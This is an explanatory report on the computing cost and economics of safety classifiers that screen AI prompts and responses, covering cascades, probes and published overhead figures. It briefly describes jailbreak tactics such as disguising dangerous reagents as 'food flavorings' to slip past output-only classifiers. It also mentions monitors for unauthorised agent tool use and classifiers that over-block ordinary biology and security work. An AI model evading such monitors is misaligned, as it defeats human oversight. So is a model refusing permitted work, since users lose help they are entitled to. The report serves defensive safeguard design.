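# The cost and economics of screening AI prompts and responses with safety classifiers

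## What is runtime screening, and what does a provider pay for?

Runtime screening means automatically checking what people send to an AI model, and what the model sends back, while they are using it. A safety classifier does this by scoring how likely text or images are to belong to a forbidden category, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. If the score is high enough, the provider can block the exchange, pass it to a less capable model or set it aside for review. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both screen their strongest models this way.

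Runtime screening takes computing power, requires staff to build and repair it, and sometimes blocks customers who were doing nothing wrong. Much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on people who have no dealings with the provider, so a provider that considers only its own costs and revenue may screen less than the public would want.

### From prompt to answer

When someone types a chemistry question into a chatbot, the software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model. Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference. A provider pays for training once per model but pays for inference on every request.

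An input classifier, which reads the prompt but not the response, usually runs first. It reads more than the message the customer typed. On the Fable models, Anthropic's most capable general-release line, the checks also cover files, web search results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A passage in an uploaded document can therefore trigger a block.

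If the prompt passes, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and most chat services show the tokens as they come. For the second check, the provider could hold back the answer until a classifier had read all of it, but the customer would have to wait with nothing to read. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an output classifier, which reads only the response, to work without this wait. After each token, it estimates from the text so far how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate passes a set level. The system has to stop quickly because the customer can already read whatever has been shown. During red-teaming (paid or invited attempts to defeat a safeguard), the researchers found that an implementation error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the content.

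Reading the response alone also leaves a gap. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to help despite its safeguards, can have the model call dangerous reagents "food flavorings" so that the response seems to be about cooking. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first and then reads the response together with the prompt, in batches of response tokens. Red-teamers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt with the exchange classifier as with the two separate classifiers.

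Nearly all traffic goes through unchanged. For the rest, the provider's simplest option is an outright block. It can also send the flagged request to a less capable model, which is called fallback. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a milder option, in which the system can add instructions that steer the model's answer when a classifier suspects an attempt to produce spam or malware. In biology, OpenAI blocks responses that its filters flag as unsafe and starts an automated review. Human reviewers join when needed, and the company may suspend the account.

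Providers run some checks after the response has been sent. Latency, the delay between sending a request and receiving the response, limits how much computation a live classifier can use. An offline classifier, which reviews past conversations, has no such limit, and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives this as the reason offline classifiers can outperform live ones. They can reveal a jailbreak that is in circulation, but only after someone has used it to get an answer.

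### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

A classifier outputs a number. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model, built at Meta, that is instructed to reply "safe" or "unsafe". Its score is the probability it assigns to the first word of its reply. OpenAI adjusts its moderation model's scores to reflect the actual likelihood of a match, so ideally about 80% of items that score 0.8 belong to the category.

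The provider chooses a threshold, and the system flags content that the classifier scores above it. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases, in which harmful content gets through, but produces more false alarms, in which the system flags harmless content. Raising it has the opposite effect. Reducing both kinds of mistake requires a better classifier.

False alarms can outnumber correct catches even when the classifier is good, because harmful prompts are rare. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, sampled prompts sent to OpenAI's models and found self-harm in 0.04% of them and hateful threats in 0.017%. At that rate for self-harm, a million prompts would include 400 that involve it. A hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless prompts would catch 360, miss 40 and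 raise about 1,000 false alarms. Roughly three in four flags would be mistakes, although the flag rate, the fraction of all traffic the system acts on, would be below 0.14%.

### Why providers train the model and screen it too

Developers also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. Customers of an API (the interface through which other companies' software uses a model) can distinguish these refusals from a classifier's intervention. When Claude declines because of its training, it replies in ordinary text, but Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that the response carries a special refusal code when a classifier intervenes.

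Jailbreaks get past refusal training, though it looks cheaper than screening because it needs no second system at inference time. Sharma and colleagues tested kinds of attack that their classifiers had not been trained on. Claude alone refused 14% of them, and Claude with classifiers refused more than 95%. Refusal training has improved a good deal since. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreaks, against 59% for its predecessor. That still leaves about one in twelve for other layers to catch, and attackers can keep trying until something works.

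Classifiers are also easier to change. According to Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, making a new classifier from fresh attack data took 30 to 40 minutes, followed by one or two hours of testing and sometimes days before it reached customers. The provider can also turn off a classifier for a vetted customer, such as a laboratory with a legitimate need, without changing anyone else's access.

Classifiers are also a poor substitute for training because they can block a bad answer but can't write a good one. In conversations about self-harm, a flat refusal may be the wrong response, and Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on how Claude should reply. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) also describes training and classifiers as layers of one defence.

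### How the practice grew

Early systems show what providers first wanted screening for. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) announced OpenAI's Moderation endpoint on 10 August 2022. The free service checked text for sexual, hateful or violent content and for the promotion of self-harm, but had no category for weapons. In a technical paper the same month, Markov and colleagues wrote that providers wanted assurance that their models would not produce content their own policies forbade, and that some business customers wanted control over content to reduce the risk to their brands.

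Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023 for anyone to download and run. Inan and colleagues complained that existing moderation tools, designed for online posts, did not separate the risk in a user's message from the risk in an AI's reply. In their example, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the AI responds with criminal planning by suggesting the user steal one from a zoo.

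Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers followed in January 2025, aimed at a narrower and much more serious set of harms. A language model generates their training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. An early prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak (one that works on most questions in a domain), but it refused far too many requests. A later version was more practical. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the method to a released model, Claude Opus 4, under the safety standard described in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the protection, but added it as a precaution. It covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

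Screening has since spread to more models and more subjects. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows that by autumn 2026 the company had classifiers on its cheaper Sonnet and Haiku models too. OpenAI has extended screening from the user's conduct to the model's. For Astra, it added classifiers that look for unauthorised behaviour by the model whenever it uses tools, at what the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls "significant compute cost".

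### What goes on the bill

Computing is the easiest cost to see. It is usually measured as compute overhead, the computing cost of screening divided by the cost of running the same model without it. Anthropic's published figures range from nearly 24% for its January 2025 system to roughly 1% for the one in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The computing cost grows with traffic because even a harmless question about a recipe has to go through the first check.

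A provider has to pay for staff and data before it screens any requests. Someone has to decide what counts as harmful, write the rules, collect or generate examples and label them. Meta's red team labelled nearly 14,000 prompts and responses for Llama Guard, a small set. The work continues after launch because attackers adapt. In 2025, for example, Anthropic was offering up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its weapons classifiers. A large provider can spread this spending over far more requests than a small one can.

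False alarms lose the provider some goodwill and may drive some customers away. Customers also lose time or get a worse answer, and those losses don't appear in the provider's accounts.

Screening can also delay responses. When an Anthropic classifier declines a streamed request before any output and a fallback model takes over, the customer waits through the failed attempt before seeing the first words. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. OpenAI avoids some delay by sometimes running its slower classifier alongside the conversation, so the user doesn't have to wait for a verdict and OpenAI can still intervene.

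A provider also needs to store some of what its customers write if it wants to spot patterns across several conversations or investigate an account. Storage itself is cheap. The main costs are protecting the records and losing business from customers who insist on zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store their prompts and responses.

### What screening may save, and for whom

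The benefit of screening is the losses it prevents, which are hard to count because they never happen. The most important is harm to other people, such as the victim of a fraud or the residents of a city where someone releases a pathogen. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction and so is not included in the price. The provider bears only part of the loss, when victims sue, a regulator imposes a fine or the publicity drives customers away.

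Whether screening is worth its cost depends heavily on what the classifier is looking for. Self-harm is a small share of traffic, but at the 2022 rate of 0.04%, a service with a hundred million prompts a day would receive 40,000 that involve it. Each case can be grave but concerns only one person or a few, and there are enough cases for a provider to measure how often its classifier errs and adjust it. To detect child abuse images already known to investigators, Anthropic compares a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each uploaded image with databases of that material. This lookup needs no judgement about meaning, but it cannot recognise new images.

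Requests about cyberattacks are harder to screen because much of the field is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. A defender testing a company's network may ask for the same things an intruder would. Anthropic tells users of its Fable models to expect frequent fallbacks even on routine security work.

Weapons capable of mass killing are the extreme case. Hardly any users want to build one, but a single success could outweigh every other loss in this account. Anthropic concedes in its 2025 safeguards report that the risk cannot be estimated from real-world statistics. A provider cannot tell from its logs whether the yearly chance of such an attack is one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, and preventing it is worth a thousand times more in the first case. Given this uncertainty, Anthropic chose caution and blocked almost all biology queries when it launched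 Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the choice on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic and that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. People with ordinary questions about biology and health triggered many false alarms until an update in August 2026, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

A competitor can try to extract a model's internal reasoning and train a cheaper model on it, a practice known as distillation. Most of the loss falls on the provider itself, so it has a reason to screen even without lawsuits or regulation. Anthropic blocks these extraction requests outright instead of sending them to a fallback model.

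## How much computing power does screening take?

Computing is the part of the cost of screening that an outsider can estimate without seeing a provider's accounts. The estimate depends on the sizes of the classifier and the model it guards, and on how much text each processes. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published a few figures, but they do not all measure the same thing.

### The arithmetic of a single token

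A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers its developer adjusts during training. To process a token, the computer uses nearly every parameter in one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass, or one run through the model, therefore takes about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters, whether the model is reading the token or writing it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) set out this rule, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still uses it. Many large models now use only some of their parameters for each token, and for them N counts only those parameters.

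A classifier built from a language model follows the same rule. Suppose it has n parameters and reads t tokens, while the model it guards has N parameters and processes T tokens. The twos cancel, which leaves:

compute overhead ≈ (n × t) / (N × T)

A classifier one-tenth the size of the main model that reads every token once adds about 10% to the computing power required. The same classifier adds a larger percentage when the main model is smaller. This matters now that Anthropic screens its cheaper models too, since a classifier the size of Claude Haiku that read everything a Haiku model processed would roughly double the computing power required.

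In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained classifiers from four smaller relatives of one Claude model and estimated that they use roughly 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much computing power as that model. They also tried linear probes, very small classifiers that read the internal activations the main model computes anyway, and put the least demanding of these at about 0.1%. The 0.1% figure is only illustrative, because the true one depends on design details that Anthropic keeps secret.

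Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with a public design and 27 billion parameters, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many. A provider could run dozens of probes on every token at little extra expense.

### Reading once or many times

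The number of tokens a classifier reads depends on how it screens a response that is still being written. If an exchange classifier started from the beginning with each new batch of tokens, it would read the prompt again for every batch.

Screening a 20,000-token prompt and a 600-token response might involve one check on the prompt and another after every 50 tokens of the response. A classifier that starts afresh at each check processes about 264,000 tokens. One that stores and reuses its intermediate results, which is called caching, processes 20,600. If the classifier is one-tenth the size of the main model, screening adds 10% to the main model's computation with caching and about 128% without it. Cunningham and colleagues credit caching with making continuous checks practical.

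The main model also has a cache, so in a long conversation it can reuse most of its earlier work and process only the newest message. If the classifier cannot do the same, T shrinks while t stays large, and the overhead rises even with the same classifier. A percentage measured on single questions may therefore be too low for long conversations.

### What the published figures measure

The oldest and best-documented figure comes from Sharma and colleagues, who in January 2025 reported a 23.7% overhead for a pair of classifiers made from Claude 3.5 Haiku and guarding the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They calculated the overhead from Anthropic's API prices and the average lengths of prompts (19,323 tokens) and responses (607 tokens) in 1,000 exchanges sampled from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They did not measure machine usage directly.

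The calculation can be reproduced from Anthropic's list prices, which were $0.80 per million input tokens for Haiku 3.5, and $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet 3.5. The input classifier processes the prompt and generates one token, while the output classifier processes the response and generates none. At those prices, the two classifiers together cost about 1.6 cents per exchange and the main model costs about 6.7 cents, so screening adds a little under 24% to the main model's cost.

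So the figure is a ratio of prices, and it equals a ratio of computing costs only if Anthropic earns a similar margin on both models. Sharma and colleagues also assumed, for simplicity, that the output classifier processed each response after it was complete rather than as it streamed. The result also depends heavily on the length of the prompts, which made up 97% of the tokens. In an exchange with 1,000 tokens each way, the same classifiers at the same prices would add only about 9% to the cost, because most of the main model's cost would then come from generating text, and the classifiers generate very little.

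A year later, Anthropic announced that its newer system adds roughly 1% to the computing power used. Most of the reduction came from having a probe screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The 1% figure is for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model.

A table in the accompanying paper lists "relative compute overhead" of 100% for the earlier pair of classifiers, 150% for a single exchange classifier, 27.8% for a two-stage system without a probe and 3.5% for the final version. These are percentages of the compute the earlier pair used, so the 3.5% does not mean that screening adds 3.5% to the compute needed to run Claude. If the earlier pair added 23.7%, the final version would add about 0.8%, which is close to Anthropic's "roughly 1%". This comparison is only approximate, because the earlier pair that Cunningham and colleagues used had a smaller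 output classifier than the pair Sharma's team measured, and it guarded a different Claude model.

Also in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the company's bioweapon classifiers are "close to 5% of total inference costs" in some models. That total includes the cost of the screening itself.

In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that the fraction of total compute devoted to safety reasoning had "ranged as high as 16%" in some recent launches. It does this reasoning with Safety Reasoner, an internal model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. The company often starts a new product with stricter policies and uses relatively large amounts of compute to apply them, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the risks are in practice. The 16% is the top of a range, and it may describe the weeks when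 screening a product uses the most compute.

Overheads and shares can be compared only after converting one to the other. An overhead of o equals a share of o/(1+o), and a share of s equals an overhead of s/(1−s). The difference is negligible at 1% but noticeable at 20%, where an overhead of 20% is a share of about 16.7%.

| Source | As published | As an overhead | As a share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
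| Sharma and colleagues, January 2025 | 23.7% overhead | 23.7% | 19.2% | Chemical weapons; Haiku 3.5 guarding Sonnet 3.5 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Up to 16% of total compute | 19.0% | 16% | Safety reasoning in some launches |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Close to 5% of inference costs | 5.3% | 5% | Bioweapons; some Claude models |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Roughly 1% overhead | 1% | 1% | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; Opus 4 traffic |

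Even after conversion, the table does not rank efficiency, so it does not show that OpenAI screens less efficiently than Anthropic. Safety Reasoner covers subjects such as self-harm as well as biology, and it checks images and video, while the Anthropic figures concern weapons alone. OpenAI also gave a maximum, while Sharma's team gave an average. Anthropic's first and last figures are safer to compare, since both concern weapons classifiers on text, but part of the fall from 23.7% to 1% comes from dividing by the computing power of a model that takes more to run.

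Academic papers often report elapsed time instead. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that content moderation added 28 milliseconds, or 9%, to the 310 milliseconds that a 13-billion-parameter model needed to respond. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), separate classifiers of 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds on a single graphics card, while a probe that shared the main model's forward pass took 4 milliseconds. These times don't measure a provider's spending, because a classifier that runs on its own chips alongside the main model may add no delay and still add its full cost to the bill.

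### Why 1% and 5% in the same month?

Amodei's 5% share is equivalent to an overhead of 5.3%, so the difference between the two measures explains almost none of the gap between his figure and the 1% that Anthropic announced. No published source appears to reconcile the two figures. Amodei does not mention the 1% figure and adds only, in a footnote, that Anthropic will keep working to make its classifiers more efficient.

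The figures may differ because Amodei had in mind an older system that was still doing the blocking. Cunningham and colleagues tested the new system from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic without deciding what customers saw. The two-stage version without a probe used 27.8% as much computing power as the earlier pair of classifiers. If that pair added 23.7%, the two-stage version would have added about 6.6%, close to Amodei's number.

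The other possibility is that the two figures describe different models. Anthropic's list price for Opus 4 was five times its price for Sonnet 4.5, the model in the shadow deployment. If prices roughly follow computing costs and the traffic is similar, screening that adds 1% to the cost of running Opus 4 would add about 5% for Sonnet 4.5. Amodei's qualification, "in some models", fits this explanation. Both explanations are guesses, and both could be partly right. Until Anthropic publishes more detail, 1% to 5% seems a fair range for screening text for weapons content on a large model, with the upper end more likely for cheaper models.

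### What the percentages mean in dollars

For a provider that spends $10 billion a year on inference, screening would cost $2.37 billion a year at the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's first system, $500 million at Amodei's figure of 5%, and $100 million at 1%.

These sums are approximate because they apply two overheads and one share to the same $10 billion. If the $10 billion is the bill before screening, the 5% share comes to $526 million. If it already includes screening, the 23.7% overhead comes to $1.92 billion and the 1% overhead to $99 million. These corrections are small compared with the differences between the three cases. A larger uncertainty is whether a percentage Anthropic calculated for one model and one kind of traffic applies to everything a provider sells.

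The assumed bill of $10 billion a year is plausible for a leading provider in late 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported from the company's amended share-offering documents that it took in $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter. The $5 billion in the title may cover training as well as inference, so it gives only a rough sense of what Anthropic pays to answer its customers. If screening takes 5% of the assumed bill, it costs $125 million a quarter, which is less than 1% of that revenue but more than a fifth of that operating loss. This is a noticeable expense, and Amodei complains that the classifiers cut into Anthropic's margins.

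At 1%, screening would cost $25 million a quarter on the same computing bill. That cost would be a weak reason for a company of this size to drop a weapons classifier.

### What raises the bill

The low figures are for text, mostly from a chat service, that Anthropic screened for a narrow set of harms, but providers now sell many other products.

Long documents cost more to screen than the 2N rule suggests. The rule leaves out most of the work of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it, and that work grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues add a second term for it:

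operations per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

Width is how many numbers the model uses to represent one token. In a model of standard proportions, the second term, attention, equals the first when the context is 12 times the width. For a width of 4,096, attention adds about 2% to the compute at 1,000 tokens and doubles it at about 49,000. Small models tend to be narrower than large ones, so a small classifier reaches this point at a shorter context than the model it screens. At 50,000 tokens, a classifier of width 4,096 takes about twice the compute that the simple rule predicts, while a model four times as wide takes only a quarter more. The overhead of screening that model with this classifier would therefore be about 60% higher than the ratio of their sizes implies.

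Caching matters much more for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Each search result, file or error message goes back into the context before the next step. If an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, a classifier with a working cache reads 200,000 tokens over the whole task. Without a cache, it rereads the whole context at every step, which adds up to about 20 million tokens. An agent that runs for hours may take well over 200 steps. It may also stop and start, so the provider must choose between holding the classifier's cache in memory and recomputing it. OpenAI's costly checks on GPT-6 Astra's tool use apply to this kind of work.

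A classifier that writes out its reasoning also costs more than one that only gives a score. Sharma and colleagues tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the classifier and had it reason in writing before giving a verdict. It wrote about 233 tokens on each prompt and another 250 on each response. At Sonnet's output price, those tokens would add about 11% to the main model's cost, not counting the cost of reading the exchange. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), a comparison of several defences, found that delay and energy use rose in step with the number of tokens a defence generated. OpenAI accepts the extra cost of Safety Reasoner because it can change a written policy faster than it can retrain a conventional classifier. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a possible compromise, a classifier that reasons in a fixed number of internal steps and writes out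 only its verdict, so its cost does not grow with the length of an explanation.

OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner to evaluate images and Sora 2 videos step by step as they are generated, so that it can stop unsafe ones before they are finished. Each extra evaluation uses more compute. OpenAI did not break the 16% figure down by product, so it is unknown how much of it came from these checks.

The overheads of separate classifiers add up when each reads all the traffic, so if each of four classifiers adds 2% to the computing, together they add 8%. In the security software in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, content moderation added 9% to the time taken, a filter for unnatural-looking text added 13.5%, and measurement and record-keeping brought the total to 28.4%. A provider can avoid some of this overhead by training one classifier to recognise several kinds of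 harm, or by adding probes, since each new probe takes almost no extra computing.

The published percentages for weapons screening are therefore closer to a minimum than to the total computing power that screening takes at a provider that also checks for cyberattacks, self-harm and misbehaving agents. They are also becoming dated, because the newest is from January 2026 and both the models and the work customers give them have changed a great deal since then.

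## How have providers made screening cheaper?

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers applied the same full check to every exchange, whatever its topic. Providers have since cut the cost mainly by using a check that needs little computing power to decide which exchanges need a more intensive one, and by reusing computation the main model has already done in processing the text. They also run some checks without making the customer wait, which makes the service faster but saves little computing power.

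### A cheap check before an expensive one

In a cascade, a cheap classifier reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. The average computing cost per exchange is:

C = c₁ + r·c₂

A cascade of two classifiers costs less than running the second classifier on every exchange as long as c₁/c₂ is below 1 − r, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the first and second classifiers and r is the fraction of exchanges that the first one escalates.

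The first classifier can wrongly flag many harmless exchanges and still be useful, because a second classifier checks them before they are blocked. Suppose the first classifier flags 10% of harmless exchanges. Few customers would tolerate a service that blocked them all. But if the second classifier clears 99% of those, the service wrongly blocks only one in every thousand harmless exchanges, and the provider pays for some extra computing.

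The second classifier checks only the exchanges that the first one flags, so it can't correct the first one's misses. If the first catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches only about 90%. Providers therefore set a low threshold for flagging at the first stage and accept many false alarms there.

In Anthropic's first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from the company's red-teaming. About 10% of traffic went on to the second classifier. The second classifier was made from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first was an internal model about a third as large. If cost is proportional to size and the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the first costs 0.33 on every exchange and the second adds an average of 0.1, for a total of 0.43. The smaller classifier therefore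 accounts for about 77% of the total cost.

The first classifier offers the most room for further savings. Halving its cost would cut the total by 38%, compared with less than 12% for halving the cost of the second. Escalating fewer exchanges would help only a little, because even with no escalation the cascade would cost 0.33 times as much as using the second classifier alone.

The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier it replaced, but only part of that saving came from the cascade. The old classifier ran on Claude Haiku 3.5. Moving to a newer model, along with some engineering work, made the classifier about three times cheaper before the cascade was added. The cascade then cut the cost by a further factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula gives with these rounded figures.

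OpenAI's cascade first sorts texts by topic. In biology and self-harm, small classifiers with high recall catch nearly everything in the category but also raise many false alarms. Safety Reasoner, a more expensive reasoning model, then reviews the texts they flag. The first classifier can be small and fast because recognising that a text is about biology is easier than recognising a weapons request.

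However, r cannot fall much below the share of traffic that concerns the topic, even if that traffic is harmless. Suppose the reasoning model uses as much computing power to review an answer as was needed to generate the answer. If 2% of a general chat service's traffic is about biology, the reviews add about 2% to the computing. For a company that sells a study aid to biology students, r would be close to 1, and the reviews would nearly double the computing. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempts to get forbidden help, so an ordinary biology question need not go to the second stage, but such attempts are harder to detect than a topic.

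### Can the first check run on an ordinary processor?

The first classifier can be simpler than a language model. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers that run on graphics processors (GPUs), the expensive chips used for most AI work, with older kinds that run on the ordinary processor (CPU) found in any server. The older classifiers count words and short strings of characters, give more weight to those that are rare in other texts, and learn which combinations tend to appear in attacks.

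The researchers collected 43,523 prompts from nine public collections, trained the classifiers on most of them and tested on the rest. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of attacks it catches; a perfect score is 1. The best CPU classifier, LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, scored 0.968. The best GPU classifier, built from a Google model with 2 billion parameters, scored 0.974. The researchers estimated that LightGBM cost $2.77 per million prompts and the GPU classifier $13.54, or 4.9 times as much. An even simpler CPU classifier scored 0.964 at an estimated 17 cents per million prompts.

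These costs are rough estimates. Majhi and colleagues multiplied the time each classifier took to process one prompt by the hourly price of a rented machine. A busy service runs many prompts on a GPU at once, which lowers the cost per prompt, so the CPU's cost advantage would probably shrink. They also timed the classifiers on more powerful machines than the ones they priced.

A more serious problem appeared when the researchers trained LightGBM on only four of the nine collections and tested it on the other five. It caught just 26% of the attacks in those five, and it was usually confident when it was wrong. GuardChain, the researchers' cascade, sends a prompt from the CPU classifier to a GPU model only when the score falls between 0.35 and 0.65. Of the unfamiliar attacks, 72.2% scored low enough to pass without reaching the GPU model. A classifier that counts words gives almost no weight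 to words that were not in its training data, so it scores an attack in new vocabulary much like ordinary text.

On this test GuardChain scored 0.573, while its GPU model alone scored 0.981 and cost 1.9 times as much. GuardChain's low score is good evidence that its CPU classifier misses unfamiliar attacks, and saving about half the money isn't worth missing most of them. A program that flagged everything would have scored even higher than the GPU model, 0.985, because 97% of the test prompts were attacks. The GPU model's published accuracy and precision imply that it flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts. The test is therefore weak evidence that the GPU model could screen real traffic, nearly all of which is harmless.

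GuardChain also suggests that letting a crude first stage make final decisions can worsen results. Before running its CPU classifier, it checks each prompt against a list of suspicious text patterns, and this check alone settled about 18% of the familiar prompts. Adding the list to LightGBM lowered the score from 0.968 to 0.909, probably because no later stage could correct the list's mistakes.

### Reading the main model's activations

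A first stage that costs almost nothing and still understands the text would remove most of the 77% in Anthropic's cascade. A linear probe comes close. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the activations, which encode what the model has worked out about the text so far. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

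p(harmful) = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W is the list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The sum before squeezing is the logit. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, a logit of 3 means about 95% and a logit of −3 about 5%.

A probe performs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or 2 × layers × width operations per token if it reads every layer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 377,000 operations for a probe on Gemma 3 27B, assuming 46 layers and a width of 4,096. The model Google released has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, so the probe would need about 667,000. That is still negligible compared with the 8 billion operations a small separate classifier needs, which is about 12,000 times as many.

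Training a probe for live use is hard because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge each response while the model is still writing it. Anthropic's researchers made two changes to address this.

They first averaged the logit over a sliding window of 16 tokens. If fifteen tokens have a logit of −3 and one has a stray logit of 20, the average is about −1.6, a probability of 17%. Without averaging, the stray token would indicate near-certain harm and stop the response. Real harm tends to show up in many tokens in a row, so it still raises the average. Much shorter or longer windows worked less well. In live use, the system replaces the window with a running score that blends in each new logit, because it then stores only one number per conversation instead of sixteen.

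The second change concerns the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. The researchers weighted the loss at each token by how harmful the probe currently thinks the text is:

L = Σₜ wₜ · ℓₜ, with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

ℓₜ is the ordinary penalty for a wrong prediction at token t, z̄ₜ is the averaged logit there, and τ sets how strongly the weighting favours high scores. They used τ = 1.

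Two conversations might open with the same harmless discussion of chemistry before one turns to weapons. That conversation is labelled harmful and the other harmless, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on the shared opening. With the weighting, a token with a logit of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a logit of −4. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, and training concentrates on the part where the conversations differ. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange still brings a heavy penalty, which suits a system where a single flag ends the response.

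The researchers tested both changes on about 7,000 red-team exchanges concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each change reduced the share of attacks that got through, and combining them reduced it most. The best probe, which read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4, missed about 1.4% of attacks. That was a lower share than the cascade's small first-stage classifier missed and almost as low as the Haiku-based second stage's, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

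### Borrowing a layer

A provider can also reuse more of the main model than a probe does. In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier and fed it the activations from the layers below. The original layer is unchanged, so the classifier cannot make the model's answers worse. They compared this method with probes and separate classifiers, using prompts about biological weapons.

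The single retrained layer did about as well as a separate classifier that needs a quarter of the main model's computing power. The layer itself needs 4.25%, by an illustrative estimate. Retraining as many as 16 layers brought no clear improvement. A probe with a running score did about as well as a separate classifier that needs 2% of the main model's computing power. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier tested, because averaging over a long text dilutes the signal from a short dangerous passage.

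Both the retrained layer and the running-score probe cut the cost more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy when used as the first stage of a cascade. The second stage in these tests was a classifier as large as the main model, so c₂ was 100%. With a budget of 5%, a cascade can escalate 4.9% of prompts if it starts with a probe costing 0.1%, but only 0.75% if it starts with a retrained layer costing 4.25%. This is why the probe did best at budgets below 5%, although it is less accurate on its own than the retrained layer.

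The tests covered only prompts. The researchers generated about 4,000 of the harmful prompts by altering a fixed set of dangerous questions, and took about 2,500 more from people who had tried to defeat other classifiers. The results justified a fuller trial of the idea, which Anthropic ran in the following months.

### Why two different classifiers work better together

When Anthropic's newer system escalates an exchange, it keeps the probe's opinion and combines it with that of the second classifier:

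z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Averaging two classifiers' scores reduces random error only if the classifiers make different mistakes. If their random errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, averaging multiplies the variance of the error by (1 + ρ)/2. This removes 5% of the variance when ρ is 0.9 and 25% when ρ is 0.5.

Two separate language models that take the same text as input after the same training are likely to misjudge the same exchanges. A probe is trained on the same examples, but its input is the internal state of the model that is about to answer. On the red-team exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores matched those of the Haiku-based classifier less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Adding the probe to the Haiku-based classifier also helped more than adding another language model, which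 costs far more to run. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison on the same data they used to test it, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

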